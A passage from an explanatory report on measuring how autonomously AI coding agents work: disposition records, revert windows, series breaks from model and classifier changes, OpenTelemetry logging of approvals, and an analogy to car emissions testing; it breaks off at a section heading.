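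Run length is an even weaker guide to output. Jellyfish Research describes long-running agents as more productive, though it found long runs in which the agent was only waiting for other software. The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.178 merged pull requests per turn, compared with 0.016 for turns below the 90th percentile of length. At an average of 0.178, at least 82% of the longest turns led to no merged pull request. The longest turns also have no advantage per minute. They last at least 94 minutes and so average at most 0.0019 merged pull requests a minute, while the shorter ones last under 8 minutes and average at least 0.0020. Long runs may still save people time, since one instruction sets off more work.

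### A proposed record of dispositions

In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026), of the consultancy PolyWise Partners, proposes that companies record which of five states each piece of agent work ended in: the agent completed it without review, a person reviewed and accepted it, a person overrode it, the agent escalated it to a person by design, or someone abandoned it partway through.

The best state depends on the product. If a company designed the agent for human review, acceptance after review is the best result, and completion without review may mean that people are skipping a safeguard. For an agent designed to work alone, completion without review is better than acceptance after review. Young describes four patterns that usage counts miss or misrepresent.

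| Pattern | What the record would show | How it looks in usage counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | Good work that people keep overriding | Healthy use |
| Permissions that are too tight | Every task of any difficulty goes to a person | Shallow use |
| Successful delegation | Many completions without review, and fewer requests | People abandoning the tool |
| Rubber-stamping | Many completions, and less and less review | The best result of all |

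A hands-off rate would be high whether people delegated successfully or approved work without checking it. Reverts could help distinguish the two, but none of Young's five states is specifically for work that people accept and later undo. Of A's 310 merged sessions, the 31 that people reverted could stay in the record as accepted. To capture reverts, a company using Young's scheme would need to add a second entry after a fixed period.

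Young specified the record but didn't build it, for two reasons. Identifying an override requires linking a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many systems don't store that link. Also, no one has published data on how common each state is. Vendors of customer-service agents report that their products resolve 40% to 85% of cases unaided, but they define "resolve" inconsistently.

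### How long to wait

The choice of a 30-day window for A and B affects the result. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that people rewrite or remove agents' code more than human code over time. *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (Vaughan, 2026) cites research by Pham and Ghaleb in which the named parts of a program survived for a median of 3 days if agents added them and 34 days if people did. Only 7.33% of agent code and 4.10% of human code churned, so the survival times probably cover only the parts that someone later removed.

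If so, a seven-day window would catch most removals of agent code and few removals of human code, which would exaggerate the difference between them. Even a 30-day window would miss more than half of the human removals. Comparing two agents may require a shorter window than comparing agents with people, but both products must have the same window. The reasons for the removals matter too. Vaughan notes that people may give agents more experimental work, and an edit to existing code can be an improvement.

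Vendors also have to wait until the 30-day window has ended for every session. If A's vendor counts October's reverts on October 31, it has tracked a session from October 1 for 30 days but one from October 30 for only one day. If merges and reverts are spread evenly over time, it would find only about half of the 31 reverts and report a kept rate of 29.5% instead of 27.9%. It could publish a provisional figure for the first seven days and the full one at the end of November.

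### Work with no merge step

Planning, operating software, analysing data and writing documents make up about 44% of the Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's study, and many of these never lead to a merge. If a vendor counted all these sessions as discarded, its kept rate couldn't exceed 56%. Each kind of work therefore needs its own evidence of whether the result was kept.

| Work | Evidence that people kept it | Evidence that they undid it |
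|---|---|---|
| Deploying or configuring software | The change is still running after 30 days | Someone rolled it back |
| Writing a document | Someone sent or published it | Someone withdrew or replaced it |
| Planning a change | A later session carried out the plan | A later session took another approach |
| Explaining code | Only the user knows | Only the user knows |

These rules can change a ranking. Suppose 150 of A's 310 unmerged sessions had produced plans that people then followed, and B had no such sessions. A's kept rate would be 42.9%, above B's 35.7%. When the logs contain no evidence of what became of the work, a vendor should label the disposition "unknown" and publish the share of sessions with that label.

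### Discarded work that was useful

Discarded work can be useful, as when a prototype shows that an idea won't work, and some discards are planned. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex command that makes several attempts at one task so that the user can pick the best. With four attempts, the user discards three even if everything goes well. The kept rate is then 25% per attempt but 100% per task, so vendors should count all attempts at a task together.

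Logs rarely show why users discarded an agent's work. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) labels the reason "unknown" for most of the rejected pull requests it examined. Vendors could ask a random sample of users whether the discarded work had helped them. About 400 answers would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

The answers could determine whether A or B has more useful sessions. People discarded 310 of A's hands-off sessions and 94 of B's. If users found the same share x of discarded sessions useful in both products, A has 279 + 310x useful sessions and B has 357 + 94x. A then has more than B if x is above about 36%.

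## Keeping a series continuous when products and models change

Comparing a product with its own past can be as misleading as comparing it with a rival. Suppose product A's hands-off rate rises from 62% in October to 70% the next April. In those six months, its vendor may have released two models, changed the starting mode and rewritten the rule for what counts as a human message. A break in series is a point after which a repeated figure no longer measures the same thing.

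A new counting rule changes an autonomy statistic even if nobody works differently, but a new model can change how people work, so a rise after its release may be real. Vendors should mark the date of both kinds of change, because readers can't tell them apart from the statistic alone. Most causes also affect some other measure, which can help readers identify them.

| What changed | Usual effect on the figure | Sign that this is the cause |
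|---|---|---|
| Faster output | Turns get shorter | Tool calls per turn stay the same |
| Parallel subagents | Turns get shorter | Working time summed over all agents stays the same |
| A new model | The longest turns jump | Only people who switched models show the jump |
| Many new users | High percentiles fall | Earlier users' turns stay the same length |
| A new default, such as Claude Code's in August 2026 | The hands-off rate jumps | People who had set their own mode show no jump |
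| A new classifier or category list | The shares of categories shift | Counts of messages and tool calls stay the same |

### Faster output and parallel work

Anthropic's Fast Mode makes a model's output 2.5 times faster but doesn't speed up its tools, so turn length falls by a smaller factor. For the average session in the logs Zhu and colleagues collected, it would cut generation time from 16.1 minutes to 6.4 and the agent's total time from 39.6 minutes to 29.9, a 24% reduction.

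The effect of a fast mode on a published figure depends on who pays for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that the mode cost up to six times the standard rate at launch, and that Anthropic recommended standard mode for longer autonomous runs. Fast mode may therefore shorten typical turns more than the longest ones. If use grows gradually as the price falls, turn length will drift downwards, with no single date to mark as a break in the series.

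Subagents can also shorten a turn without changing the amount of work done. Three ten-minute jobs take 30 minutes one after another but 10 minutes side by side, so the turn can be 20 minutes shorter. Dividing up work can also distort figures that don't measure time. Anthropic found that Claude Code splits coding jobs into smaller requests to the developer interface, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. Coding grew as a share of that traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, yet the ten most common tasks stayed at about a third of the total. That share held steady partly because of how the software divides a job, so it doesn't rule out that work was becoming more concentrated.

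Several product changes can also arrive at once. Anthropic's *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026) announced a new model, Opus 4.8, workflows for coordinating large tasks, and a lower price for Fast Mode. If turns had become shorter that week, a before-and-after comparison couldn't have shown which change was responsible. The week's releases ran from version 2.1.150 to 2.1.157, so even a weekly average could mix eight versions of the product.

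### New models and new users

Jellyfish Research plotted the longest turns in Claude Code separately for each model. On Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile held steady at about 70 to 100 minutes. On Opus 4.7, it started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models are increasing the time agents can run, but 90 minutes is within Opus 4.6's range. The spike may show people testing the new model's limits, as Jellyfish Research suggests, or it may be partly noise, since a day with 3,000 turns on the new model has only three above the 99.9th percentile.

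New users can lower the same percentile. After mid-January 2026, Anthropic's own figure slipped from over 45 minutes. Anthropic suggests this happened because its user base was doubling and because people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work tasks. Fast Mode can't have started the decline, because it launched with Opus 4.6 in February.

The doubling alone could have caused a much larger fall. Suppose the newcomers ran as many turns as existing users but no long ones. The longest 0.1% of all turns would then be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the new 99.9th percentile would equal their old 99.8th. In Jellyfish's data, turn length rises from 27 minutes at the 99th percentile to 94 at the 99.9th. If turn length rises at the same rate in Anthropic's data, its figure would drop from 45 minutes to about 31. Newcomers with no long turns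 would need to account for only about 12% of turns to cause a drop to 42 minutes, the lower figure in Anthropic's study.

This shows that user growth alone could have shortened the longest turns, but not that it did. Anthropic could test this by tracking only the people who were already using Claude Code in December. If their longest turns also became shorter, that would support the holiday explanation.

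Seasonal changes can look like trends in other figures too. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter breaks in some countries and partly to an influx of more casual users. The effect of the breaks should reverse when term starts, but the effect of the new users may last.

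### A classifier that changed between reports

The Anthropic Economic Index used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to label conversations in its early 2025 edition and Sonnet 4 in its September edition. To measure the effect of the switch, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (*The Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025) labelled the August conversations with both models.

| Conversations from | Model that labelled them | Share labelled automation |
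|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Sonnet 3.7 | 45% |
| August 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 49% |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |

The choice of model affects one of the September edition's main claims, that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time. With Sonnet 4 as the classifier, automation led by 49% to 47%. With Sonnet 3.7, automation was 45%, so augmentation would still have been ahead unless the model had left more than 10% of conversations unclassified, compared with about 4% for Sonnet 4. The claim that people were delegating more is better supported. Appel and colleagues found that directive conversations rose significantly with either model across a wide range of occupations.

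The next edition reported that automation had fallen back by 4 points, the same as the gap between the two models in August. It also switched the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effects of such switches as modest and suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, had made use more collaborative. But even a modest effect matters when the change is only 4 points. The share of directive conversations fell more, from 39% to 32%, so some of the shift is probably real. Relabelling the November conversations with Sonnet 4 would show how much.

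Sampling can also break a series. Early editions of the Index each used one seven-day sample, while the June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) samples continuously. It found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample that included April 14 would have greatly overstated how much tax work people give Claude.

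### What a smooth line can show

Anthropic argues that better models weren't the only reason its longest turns grew, because the growth was smooth across model releases. It also points to growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product.

The smooth line is evidence that users didn't all switch to each new model at once and immediately let it run longer. But gradual adoption would hide any step a new model caused. Suppose one model comes out in week 0 and another in week 7, each eventually adds 10 minutes to the figure, and users move to each one evenly over seven weeks. The figure then climbs from 25 minutes to 45 over 14 weeks, at about 1.4 minutes a week, with no visible step. A high percentile wouldn't rise in exact proportion to the share of users who had switched, but the line could still look smooth.

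Two other things could hide a jump in the series. Anthropic's chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which spreads a one-day jump over a week. That would blur a large jump but not remove it. A new model may also finish the same work faster while people give it bigger jobs, and these effects could partly cancel out.

The later data is less smooth. The newsletter Latent Space reads Anthropic's chart as showing a dip when the number of users doubled, then a rebound when Opus 4.6 was released. The rebound fits an effect of the new model's capability, but a single rebound could easily have another cause.

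Jellyfish's results show that the longest turns on Opus 4.6 stayed level for about two months. They should have kept growing if people were steadily trusting agents with more freedom whatever the model. However, the most ambitious users may have moved to Opus 4.7, which would have kept the longest turns on Opus 4.6 shorter.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed give better support to Anthropic's conclusion. The June edition of the Index rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much decision-making people leave to Claude. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Among conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Conversations that produced a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, and a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. The product evidently matters, but different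 people choose each one, and a gap between products at one time doesn't explain growth within one product.

A more direct test would line up users by the day they first used a new model. If their turns became longer on that day, the model is the likely cause. If their turns grew at the same pace before and after, trust or product improvements are more likely causes.

### The Census Bureau's new question

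Official statisticians face the same problem when they reword a survey. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. It then changed the wording to "in any business function", and about 18% said yes. A bakery that used AI only to write job adverts would probably have answered no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one.

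Very little of the 8-point jump can be ordinary growth. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend to the old series, which ended on October 5, 2025, and finds that adoption grew 4.4 points a year from August 2024. At that pace, adoption would have risen about 0.8 points in the ten weeks to December 14. The other 7 points or so must come from the new question, unless adoption suddenly accelerated.

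A change in the sample isn't a good explanation either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* shows that the Bureau draws a new sample every year and that one sample year ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so it covered both wordings. But a government shutdown stopped data collection from October 1 to November 13, and the new question began on November 17, so the two wordings never ran side by side. That day, the Bureau also introduced an AI supplement with questions on 15 business functions, which could have affected how firms answered.

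The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) handles the break sensibly by explaining the rewording and reporting growth only from December 2025, when every firm was answering the new question. From then until May 2026, use stayed between 17% and 20%. The company Ramp, in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, reports that measured adoption "nearly doubled" and attributes this to the rewording. Ramp has its own index of AI adoption, so it has an interest in the Bureau's old figure being too low, but its explanation matches the Bureau's.

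A change in weighting can add a second break. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most of the difference between the old 10% and the 32% comes from the new question and the new weights, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that adoption had tripled.

### Converting new figures to the old scale

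If the old and new definitions overlap for a time, a vendor can join the two series by chain linking, which uses the ratio between them in the overlap to convert later figures. Suppose a vendor's hands-off rate has always excluded any session in which a person approved an action. The vendor decides to ignore approvals of file edits, so more sessions qualify. In the overlap month the old definition gives 30% and the new one 42%. Some months later the new definition gives 45%. On the old scale this is

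$$45\% \times \frac{30}{42} = 32.1\%$$

The linked series rises by about 2 points, whereas comparing the old 30% directly with the new 45% would give a rise of 15.

The calculation assumes the ratio stays at 30 to 42. In the overlap month, 12 of every 42 hands-off sessions qualified only because the vendor had stopped counting edit approvals. Under the old definition, the later figure would still be 30% if the whole increase from 42% to 45% came from such sessions, and 33% if none of it did.

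The link fails badly when both definitions start counting the same sessions. If the vendor makes auto mode the default and people stop approving edits altogether, the old definition would give 45%, the same as the new one, but the link would still give 32.1%.

The linking method also matters more as the rate moves away from its level in the overlap month. Instead of applying the ratio to the rate, a vendor could subtract the 12-point gap or apply the ratio to the odds (the share of hands-off sessions divided by the share of all others).

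| Rate on the new definition | Using the ratio | Subtracting the gap | Using the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 48.0% | 47.0% |
| 84% | 60.0% | 72.0% | 75.7% |

The three methods differ by less than a percentage point at 45% and by almost 16 points at 84%. Using a ratio to convert old rates to the new scale can also give impossible results, such as turning 80% into 112%. A large gap between methods suggests that the vendor needs a new overlap.

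Chance also adds error. If the overlap covers 1,000 sessions, of which 420 count under the new definition and 300 under both, the linked figure of 32.1% has a margin of about 2 points either way. The same error affects every later month, so it shifts the level of the series without creating a false trend. Each new link adds its own error, so after three such links the margin grows from about 6% of the figure to about 10%.

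A reader can only roughly link the old and new wordings of the Census question. Extending the old trend to December gives about 10.8%, compared with 18% under the new wording, a ratio of 0.6. At that ratio, the 19.8% of firms that reported using AI in the period ending May 3, 2026 would be about 12% under the old wording. Nobody can check the ratio without a period in which both wordings were used.

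### Preparing for the next change

Vendors can't avoid changing their products, but four habits make it possible to connect the figures afterwards.

1. Stamp every session with its versions. The record should include the model, the product version, the approval mode, the speed setting and the version of the counting rule. With these stamps, a vendor can split a series by model, as Jellyfish Research did, or leave out Fast Mode sessions.
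2. Run the old and new definitions together on the same sessions for at least a month. Appel and colleagues' double labelling of the August data is an overlap of this kind. A session can't run under two defaults, so for a change of default the vendor would keep a random group of accounts on the old one. The overlap should also avoid unusual periods such as the end-of-year holidays.
3. Follow a fixed cohort of users. If the rate for all users falls from 40% to 36% while the rate among people who joined before the change rises from 40% to 41%, newcomers probably caused the fall. Cohorts shrink as people leave, so a vendor can start a new one every quarter and compare it with the previous one while both are active.
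4. Recompute the past from stored logs. Anthropic applied the same classifiers to Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, so a change of classifier can't explain the fall in debugging over those months. This works only if the vendor kept what the new definition needs. A log that never recorded who wrote each message can't yield a corrected count of human messages.

Privacy rules and customers' deletion requests limit how much a vendor can store. Where they allow it, a random sample of 1,000 sessions a month is enough to recompute a percentage to within about 3 points. But if people with sensitive work delete more of their sessions, the recomputed figures will under-represent them, so the vendor should check that applying the old definition to the stored sample still gives the originally published figure.

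## Recording agent activity in a shared format

Stored logs let a vendor recompute its own figures, but comparing two products also requires both vendors to log the same events and define them the same way. Each vendor currently uses its own names and rules.

### Traces and spans

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, already publishes common formats and tools for recording what software does, and many monitoring products accept its data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values called attributes. Spans can contain other spans, and a trace is the tree of spans that one request sets off. Programs can also send events, which mark a single moment, and metrics, which are running counts and measurements.

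TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what counts as a call to a language model. OpenTelemetry therefore also publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and definitions for spans and attributes. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that traditional tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. The conventions for generative AI (GenAI) add spans for this.

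In its April 2026 version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations. Three of them cover most of what an agent does:

- `invoke_agent`: a person or program gives an agent a job.
- `chat`: the agent's software sends a request to the language model.
- `execute_tool`: the agent makes a tool call.

The list has no operation for a workflow, which is a planned series of steps that can involve several agents. Greptime's guide from May nevertheless describes "Agent & Workflow Spans" as one layer of the conventions. Claude Code uses its own identifier, which it adds to the events of every agent in the same workflow run.

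Spans can also record how many tokens the model read and wrote, and an identifier for the conversation, which products call a session or thread. Subtracting a span's start time from its end time gives its duration.

### The record of one short run

Suppose a product that follows these conventions does the auth.ts job, and a person approves both test runs and the edit. The record has ten spans, with times and token counts invented for this example.

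| Step | Operation | Starts at | Lasts | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job | `invoke_agent` | 0 s | 69 s | 47,800 | 940 |
| Model asks to run the tests | `chat` | 0 s | 4 s | 10,000 | 100 |
| First test run | `execute_tool` | 24 s | 8 s | | |
| Model asks to read two files | `chat` | 32 s | 4 s | 10,600 | 80 |
| Read auth.ts | `execute_tool` | 36 s | 1 s | | |
| Read its tests | `execute_tool` | 36 s | 1 s | | |
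| Model asks for the edit and a second test run | `chat` | 37 s | 10 s | 13,000 | 700 |
| Edit | `execute_tool` | 52 s | 1 s | | |
| Second test run | `execute_tool` | 58 s | 8 s | | |
| Model reports the result | `chat` | 66 s | 3 s | 14,200 | 60 |

The model calls and tool calls cover 39 of the 69 seconds. For the other 30 seconds, the product was waiting for the person, who took 20 seconds over the first approval and 5 seconds over each of the others. The record doesn't identify these gaps as approvals. A slow computer or a software reviewer would have left the same gaps, so an analyst couldn't tell whether the session ran without human approval.

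Another product might start the tool span when the model asks for the tool, before the person approves it. The first test run would then last 28 seconds and the gap would disappear. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own tracing avoids this ambiguity by splitting each tool span into one part for the permission decision and one for the execution. This tracing is in beta and off by default.

If the person then asks for the documentation update, the product would add a second `invoke_agent` span with the same conversation identifier. An analyst can count turns by counting these spans, excluding those of subagents, which are nested inside another agent's span.

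### Still in development

The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* gives their status as "Development", which means that names and definitions can still change, although a few general-purpose attributes in the same documents, such as the error type and the server address, are labeled "Stable". The project no longer maintains the conventions in the old documentation, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. TrueFoundry explains that OpenTelemetry deprecated the old definitions only because it moved them to a separate repository, where they are still labeled "Development". The new repository had 123 open issues in May 2026.

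| Version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1.36.0 and earlier | Existing tools keep sending this version by default |
| After 1.36.0 | Users of those tools must switch on the newer names with a setting |
| 1.42.0 | The GenAI conventions moved to their own repository |
| By October 2026 | The attribute for tokens written to a cache had a new name |

Two products can therefore follow the conventions and still send different attribute names. A dashboard that adds up only the new cache attribute would show zero for a product that sends the old one.

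The conventions also have competitors. OpenInference, which the monitoring company Arize AI maintains, sends its data through OpenTelemetry but labels each span with a kind, such as LLM, tool or agent. These labels are simple to translate, since the conventions' `execute_tool` span and OpenInference's tool span describe the same step. Vendors' own attribute names are harder to reconcile. Claude Code doesn't set the conventions' token attributes, while Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, sends some GenAI attributes alongside its own.

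### Nine items that autonomy figures need

The table compares the agent and model spans in OpenTelemetry's April 2026 conventions with the fields that three products add.

| Item | In the conventions | In products' own logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human message | Optional text with the role "user", which doesn't show whether a person or software wrote it | Claude Code logs every prompt, including on turns it starts by itself |
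| Approval | No | All three products log it |
| Who or what approved | No | Codex distinguishes users, settings and an automated reviewer |
| Approval mode | No | Gemini CLI attaches the current mode to all its data |
| Interruption | No direct field | Gemini CLI logs why each agent run ended |
| Active and idle time | Start and end times, with no reason for gaps | Claude Code counts the user's active time separately from the software's |
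| Subagents | Yes, as agent spans inside another span | Claude Code logs each subagent's run time and number of tool calls |
| Task type | No, only a free-text description of the agent | Organisations can add their own labels to Claude Code's data |
| Disposition | No | Claude Code counts the commits and pull requests it creates |

The conventions fully cover only subagents. Vendors leave the largest gaps in task type and disposition. A count of commits doesn't show whether people kept the code, but Claude Code can log the identifier of each commit it makes. A company that turns this on could check its repository 30 days later to see whether each change is still there.

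Jellyfish Research found no field that directly showed whether a person or a script had launched Claude Code. Anthropic's October documentation describes an attribute for metrics, `app.entrypoint`, that companies can switch on to record which part of the product started a session, such as its Slack integration. It would help Jellyfish Research only if its customers had switched it on and if its values separate scripts from people at a terminal.

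### How three products log approvals

All three command-line agents can export their logs through OpenTelemetry, but the export is off by default. They record approvals differently, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* and Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*.

| | Claude Code, October 2026 | Codex, May 2026 | Gemini CLI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Accept or reject | Approved or denied, with separate values for session-wide approval and for abort | Accept, reject, automatic accept or modify |
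| Source of the decision | Settings, a custom script, or one of four kinds of user response | Settings or user | Only the difference between "accept" and "auto_accept" |
| Approval mode | An event at each change of mode | The policy at the start of each conversation | The current mode on all data, and the time spent in each mode |

The same label can cover different events in different products. "Accept" in Claude Code includes tool calls that ran without a permission prompt, whereas Gemini CLI has a separate value for automatic acceptance. Gemini CLI is also the only one of the three with a value for cases where a person changes a proposed action before it runs.

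For the auth.ts job in Manual mode, Claude Code would log five decisions. The two file reads have the source `config`, which means the software decided without prompting anyone. If the person chooses "Yes" each time, the two test runs and the edit have the source `user_temporary`. In auto mode, all five have the source `config`, so the test runs, which the classifier reviewed, look the same as the file reads, which it didn't review.

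Anthropic's November documentation for Cowork describes two new fields on each decision, the approval mode and the classifier's verdict, which can be "allow", "block" or one of two values for a failed check. The source is still `config`, so an analyst who looks only at the source would group a call that the classifier blocked with a call that an administrator's rule allowed.

In March 2026, OpenAI changed Codex to log approvals by its automated reviewer with the source `automated_reviewer`, separate from `user` and `config`. OpenAI's May documentation still lists only `user` and `config`, so an analyst who followed it might discard the `automated_reviewer` entries as errors or count them as human approvals.

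Saved answers cause a subtler problem, because Claude Code logs them differently in different kinds of session. Suppose the person answers the first request to run the tests with "Yes, and don't ask again". In an interactive session, Claude Code logs that choice as a user decision and the second test run as `config`, so the log has one human approval. In a session launched by a script, it also logs every later action that matches the saved rule as a user decision. A script that runs the tests every night could therefore log many user approvals when no one was present.

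### Linking requests into sessions

Anthropic has said it can't reliably group API requests into sessions. The auth.ts job, for example, would reach Anthropic as four separate model requests, and the hands-off rate depends on what happened across all four.

A provider could group requests into sessions by matching their text, since an agent's software usually sends the conversation so far with each new request. This fails when the software shortens the history to save space, and when a subagent starts with fresh text. For example, if a person sends two messages in one session and the software shortens the history between them, matching by text would split the session into two with one human message each. Both could then count as hands-off, although the real session doesn't.

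The conversation identifier in OpenTelemetry's conventions is a better solution, but products don't have to supply it if they don't have one available. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lets developers who manage the conversation history themselves choose whether to add it. The identifier also goes to whoever collects the telemetry, usually the customer, so the model provider would see it only if the customer's software sent it with each request.

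Claude Code already does something similar. If the user has turned on tracing and connects directly to Anthropic, each model request includes a header that links it to the trace on the user's computer. Each prompt starts a new trace, so the header groups requests into turns but not sessions. Other companies could have their agents send a session identifier in the same way, if they were willing to let the provider see which requests belong together.

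### Five extra fields

Five short fields, added to the conventions, would let anyone with the logs calculate the hands-off rate by the same rule for every product.

| Proposed field | Recorded on | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Each message the agent receives | Person, software, another agent |
| Decider | Each tool call | Person, software reviewer, saved rule, nobody |
| Outcome | Each tool call | Allowed, changed, refused, unanswered |
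| Mode | Each tool call | Person decides, software checks, unchecked |
| Ending | Each turn | Finished, asked a question, interrupted, reached a limit, failed |

The calculation itself needs only the first two fields and a session identifier:

$$\text{hands-off rate} = \frac{\text{sessions with } m = 1 \text{ and } a = 0}{\text{all sessions that a person started}}$$

Here m is the number of messages that people wrote in the session, including the first instruction, and a is the number of tool calls that a person decided whether to allow. A refusal counts as human involvement because the person had to step in. The rule excludes sessions started by a script or schedule, which vendors can report separately.

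The other three fields help readers interpret the result. The mode field lets them calculate a separate rate for each approval mode. The outcome and ending fields would identify sessions that were hands-off only because the software refused every action, or because the agent asked a question that nobody answered.

To see how much the first two fields matter, suppose people start 100 sessions in a product. In 45, the agent works without further input after the first instruction. In 15, an automated reviewer approves an action. In 10, the product sends the agent an automatic reminder. In the other 30, a person writes again or answers a prompt.

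| Counting rule | Hands-off rate |
|---|---|
| Only people count | 70% |
| The log counts the software reviewer as a person | 55% |
| The log counts automatic reminders as human messages | 60% |
| The log does both | 45% |

The 25-point range is wider than the gap between products A and B, and it comes entirely from labeling the same events differently.

Most of the values already exist under other names. Claude Code's `user_temporary` and Codex's `user` would both become "person", and Codex's `automated_reviewer` would become "software reviewer". Vendors would need a bigger change to record authors, because Claude Code's prompt event has no attribute for who wrote the prompt. All five fields are short labels, so a vendor could keep them without storing anything people typed.

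### What shared names cannot fix

The same name can refer to different quantities. OpenTelemetry's attribute for input tokens includes tokens read from or written to a cache, while Claude Code's `input_tokens` leaves them out. If 13,000 of the 14,200 input tokens in the last step of the auth.ts run were read from the cache and 1,100 were written to it, OpenTelemetry's attribute would be 14,200 and Claude Code's would be 100. Anthropic documents the conversion, but an analyst has to know that it is necessary.

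Definitions of a session are harder to convert. In Claude Code, the `/clear` command starts a new session identifier, while resuming an old session normally keeps its identifier. If a user clears the history before asking for the documentation update, one session that isn't hands-off becomes two that can each count as hands-off. A shared identifier would record both cases accurately, but the same work would still produce different hands-off rates.

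The meaning of a logged value can also change while its name stays the same. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged some failed permission requests as user refusals, but it now logs them as `config`. A chart of refusals spanning that change would show a drop even if users refused just as often.

If fields are optional, missing data can leave a wide range of possible hands-off rates. Suppose only 700 of product B's 1,000 sessions record who approved each action, and 329 of those 700 (47%) are hands-off. The rate for all 1,000 sessions could be anywhere from 32.9%, if none of the other 300 were hands-off, to 62.9%, if all of them were. An analyst who reads a missing field as "nobody approved" will lean towards the higher figure.

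Privacy also limits the conventions. OpenTelemetry makes message text optional and warns that the text is likely to contain sensitive information, and Claude Code and Codex both remove users' prompts from their logs by default. Gemini CLI includes prompts once someone turns on telemetry, unless they change another setting. Without the text, nobody can sort sessions by task type afterwards, so only the vendor or customer that holds the conversations can standardise for the mix of work. Removing the text doesn't make a log anonymous. Cowork's exports include the paths of the folders that users connect, and for customers with Anthropic accounts they always include the user's email address.

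Finally, a common format doesn't give outsiders access to the logs. The detailed exports go to a system that the customer chooses. Codex also sends anonymous usage metrics to OpenAI unless the user turns them off. These metrics include turn durations, turns per thread and the results of approval requests. OpenAI could publish totals from them without reading any conversations, but nobody else can calculate those totals.

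A company that wants to apply one rule to its own logs should turn on the exports before it needs them and also save the session transcripts. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, about when a company tracking the work for 30 days would want to review them.

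## Running the same test on every product

Correcting field data can only partly remove the differences between two products' users, settings and work. The alternative is to test every product on the same tasks, with the same rules for its settings and the same user behaviour. Car regulators have used standard tests for decades and have learned how such tests can become less like real use.

### The driving cycle

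Carmakers measure a car's official fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions in a laboratory test that regulators prescribe. In the old test, the New European Driving Cycle, the car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes and 11 km, following a fixed pattern of speeds with gentle acceleration and a brief peak of 120 km/h. Buyers could compare the results because every car followed the same pattern, although few people drive that way.

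The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compares the official values with emissions on the road. According to ICCT (2016), cars emitted about 9% more CO2 than their official value in 2001 and about 42% more in 2015. If the gap had been the same for every car and every year, the official values would still have been comparable. Because the gap grew, CO2 emissions on the road have fallen less than half as much as the official values since 2001.

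Some manufacturers also cheated. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), analysis by the ICCT led to the scandal's exposure in 2015. The software hid nitrogen oxide emissions, so it doesn't explain the gap in CO2. That gap could grow without fraud because the rules let manufacturers prepare the test car, for instance by fully charging its battery beforehand.

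From September 2017, the EU phased in a longer and faster test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure. ICCT (2017) called it "a step in the right direction" but warned that it wouldn't close the gap alone. According to a European Commission report on the rules, the EU later added two checks outside the laboratory. New cars must carry a meter that records fuel use on the road, and national authorities must verify the official values by testing cars already in service.

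*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) measured the gap for cars other than plug-in hybrids in two ways.

| Cars registered | Test | Gap in drivers' fuel logs from a German website | Gap in on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | No meters |
| 2016 | Old | About 37% | No meters |
| 2021 to 2023 | New | 11–12% | 18–19% |

The new test greatly reduced the gap, but the gap has since begun to widen again. The two columns differ partly because the website attracts private owners and includes few company cars, so the result of a check against real use also depends on which users it covers.

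Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions of the average new car fell by 28%, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15%. Without zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and estimated on-road emissions by 1%. Similarly, a vendor could report rising scores on a standard agent test while its users notice almost no change.

### The plug-in hybrid's assumed electric share

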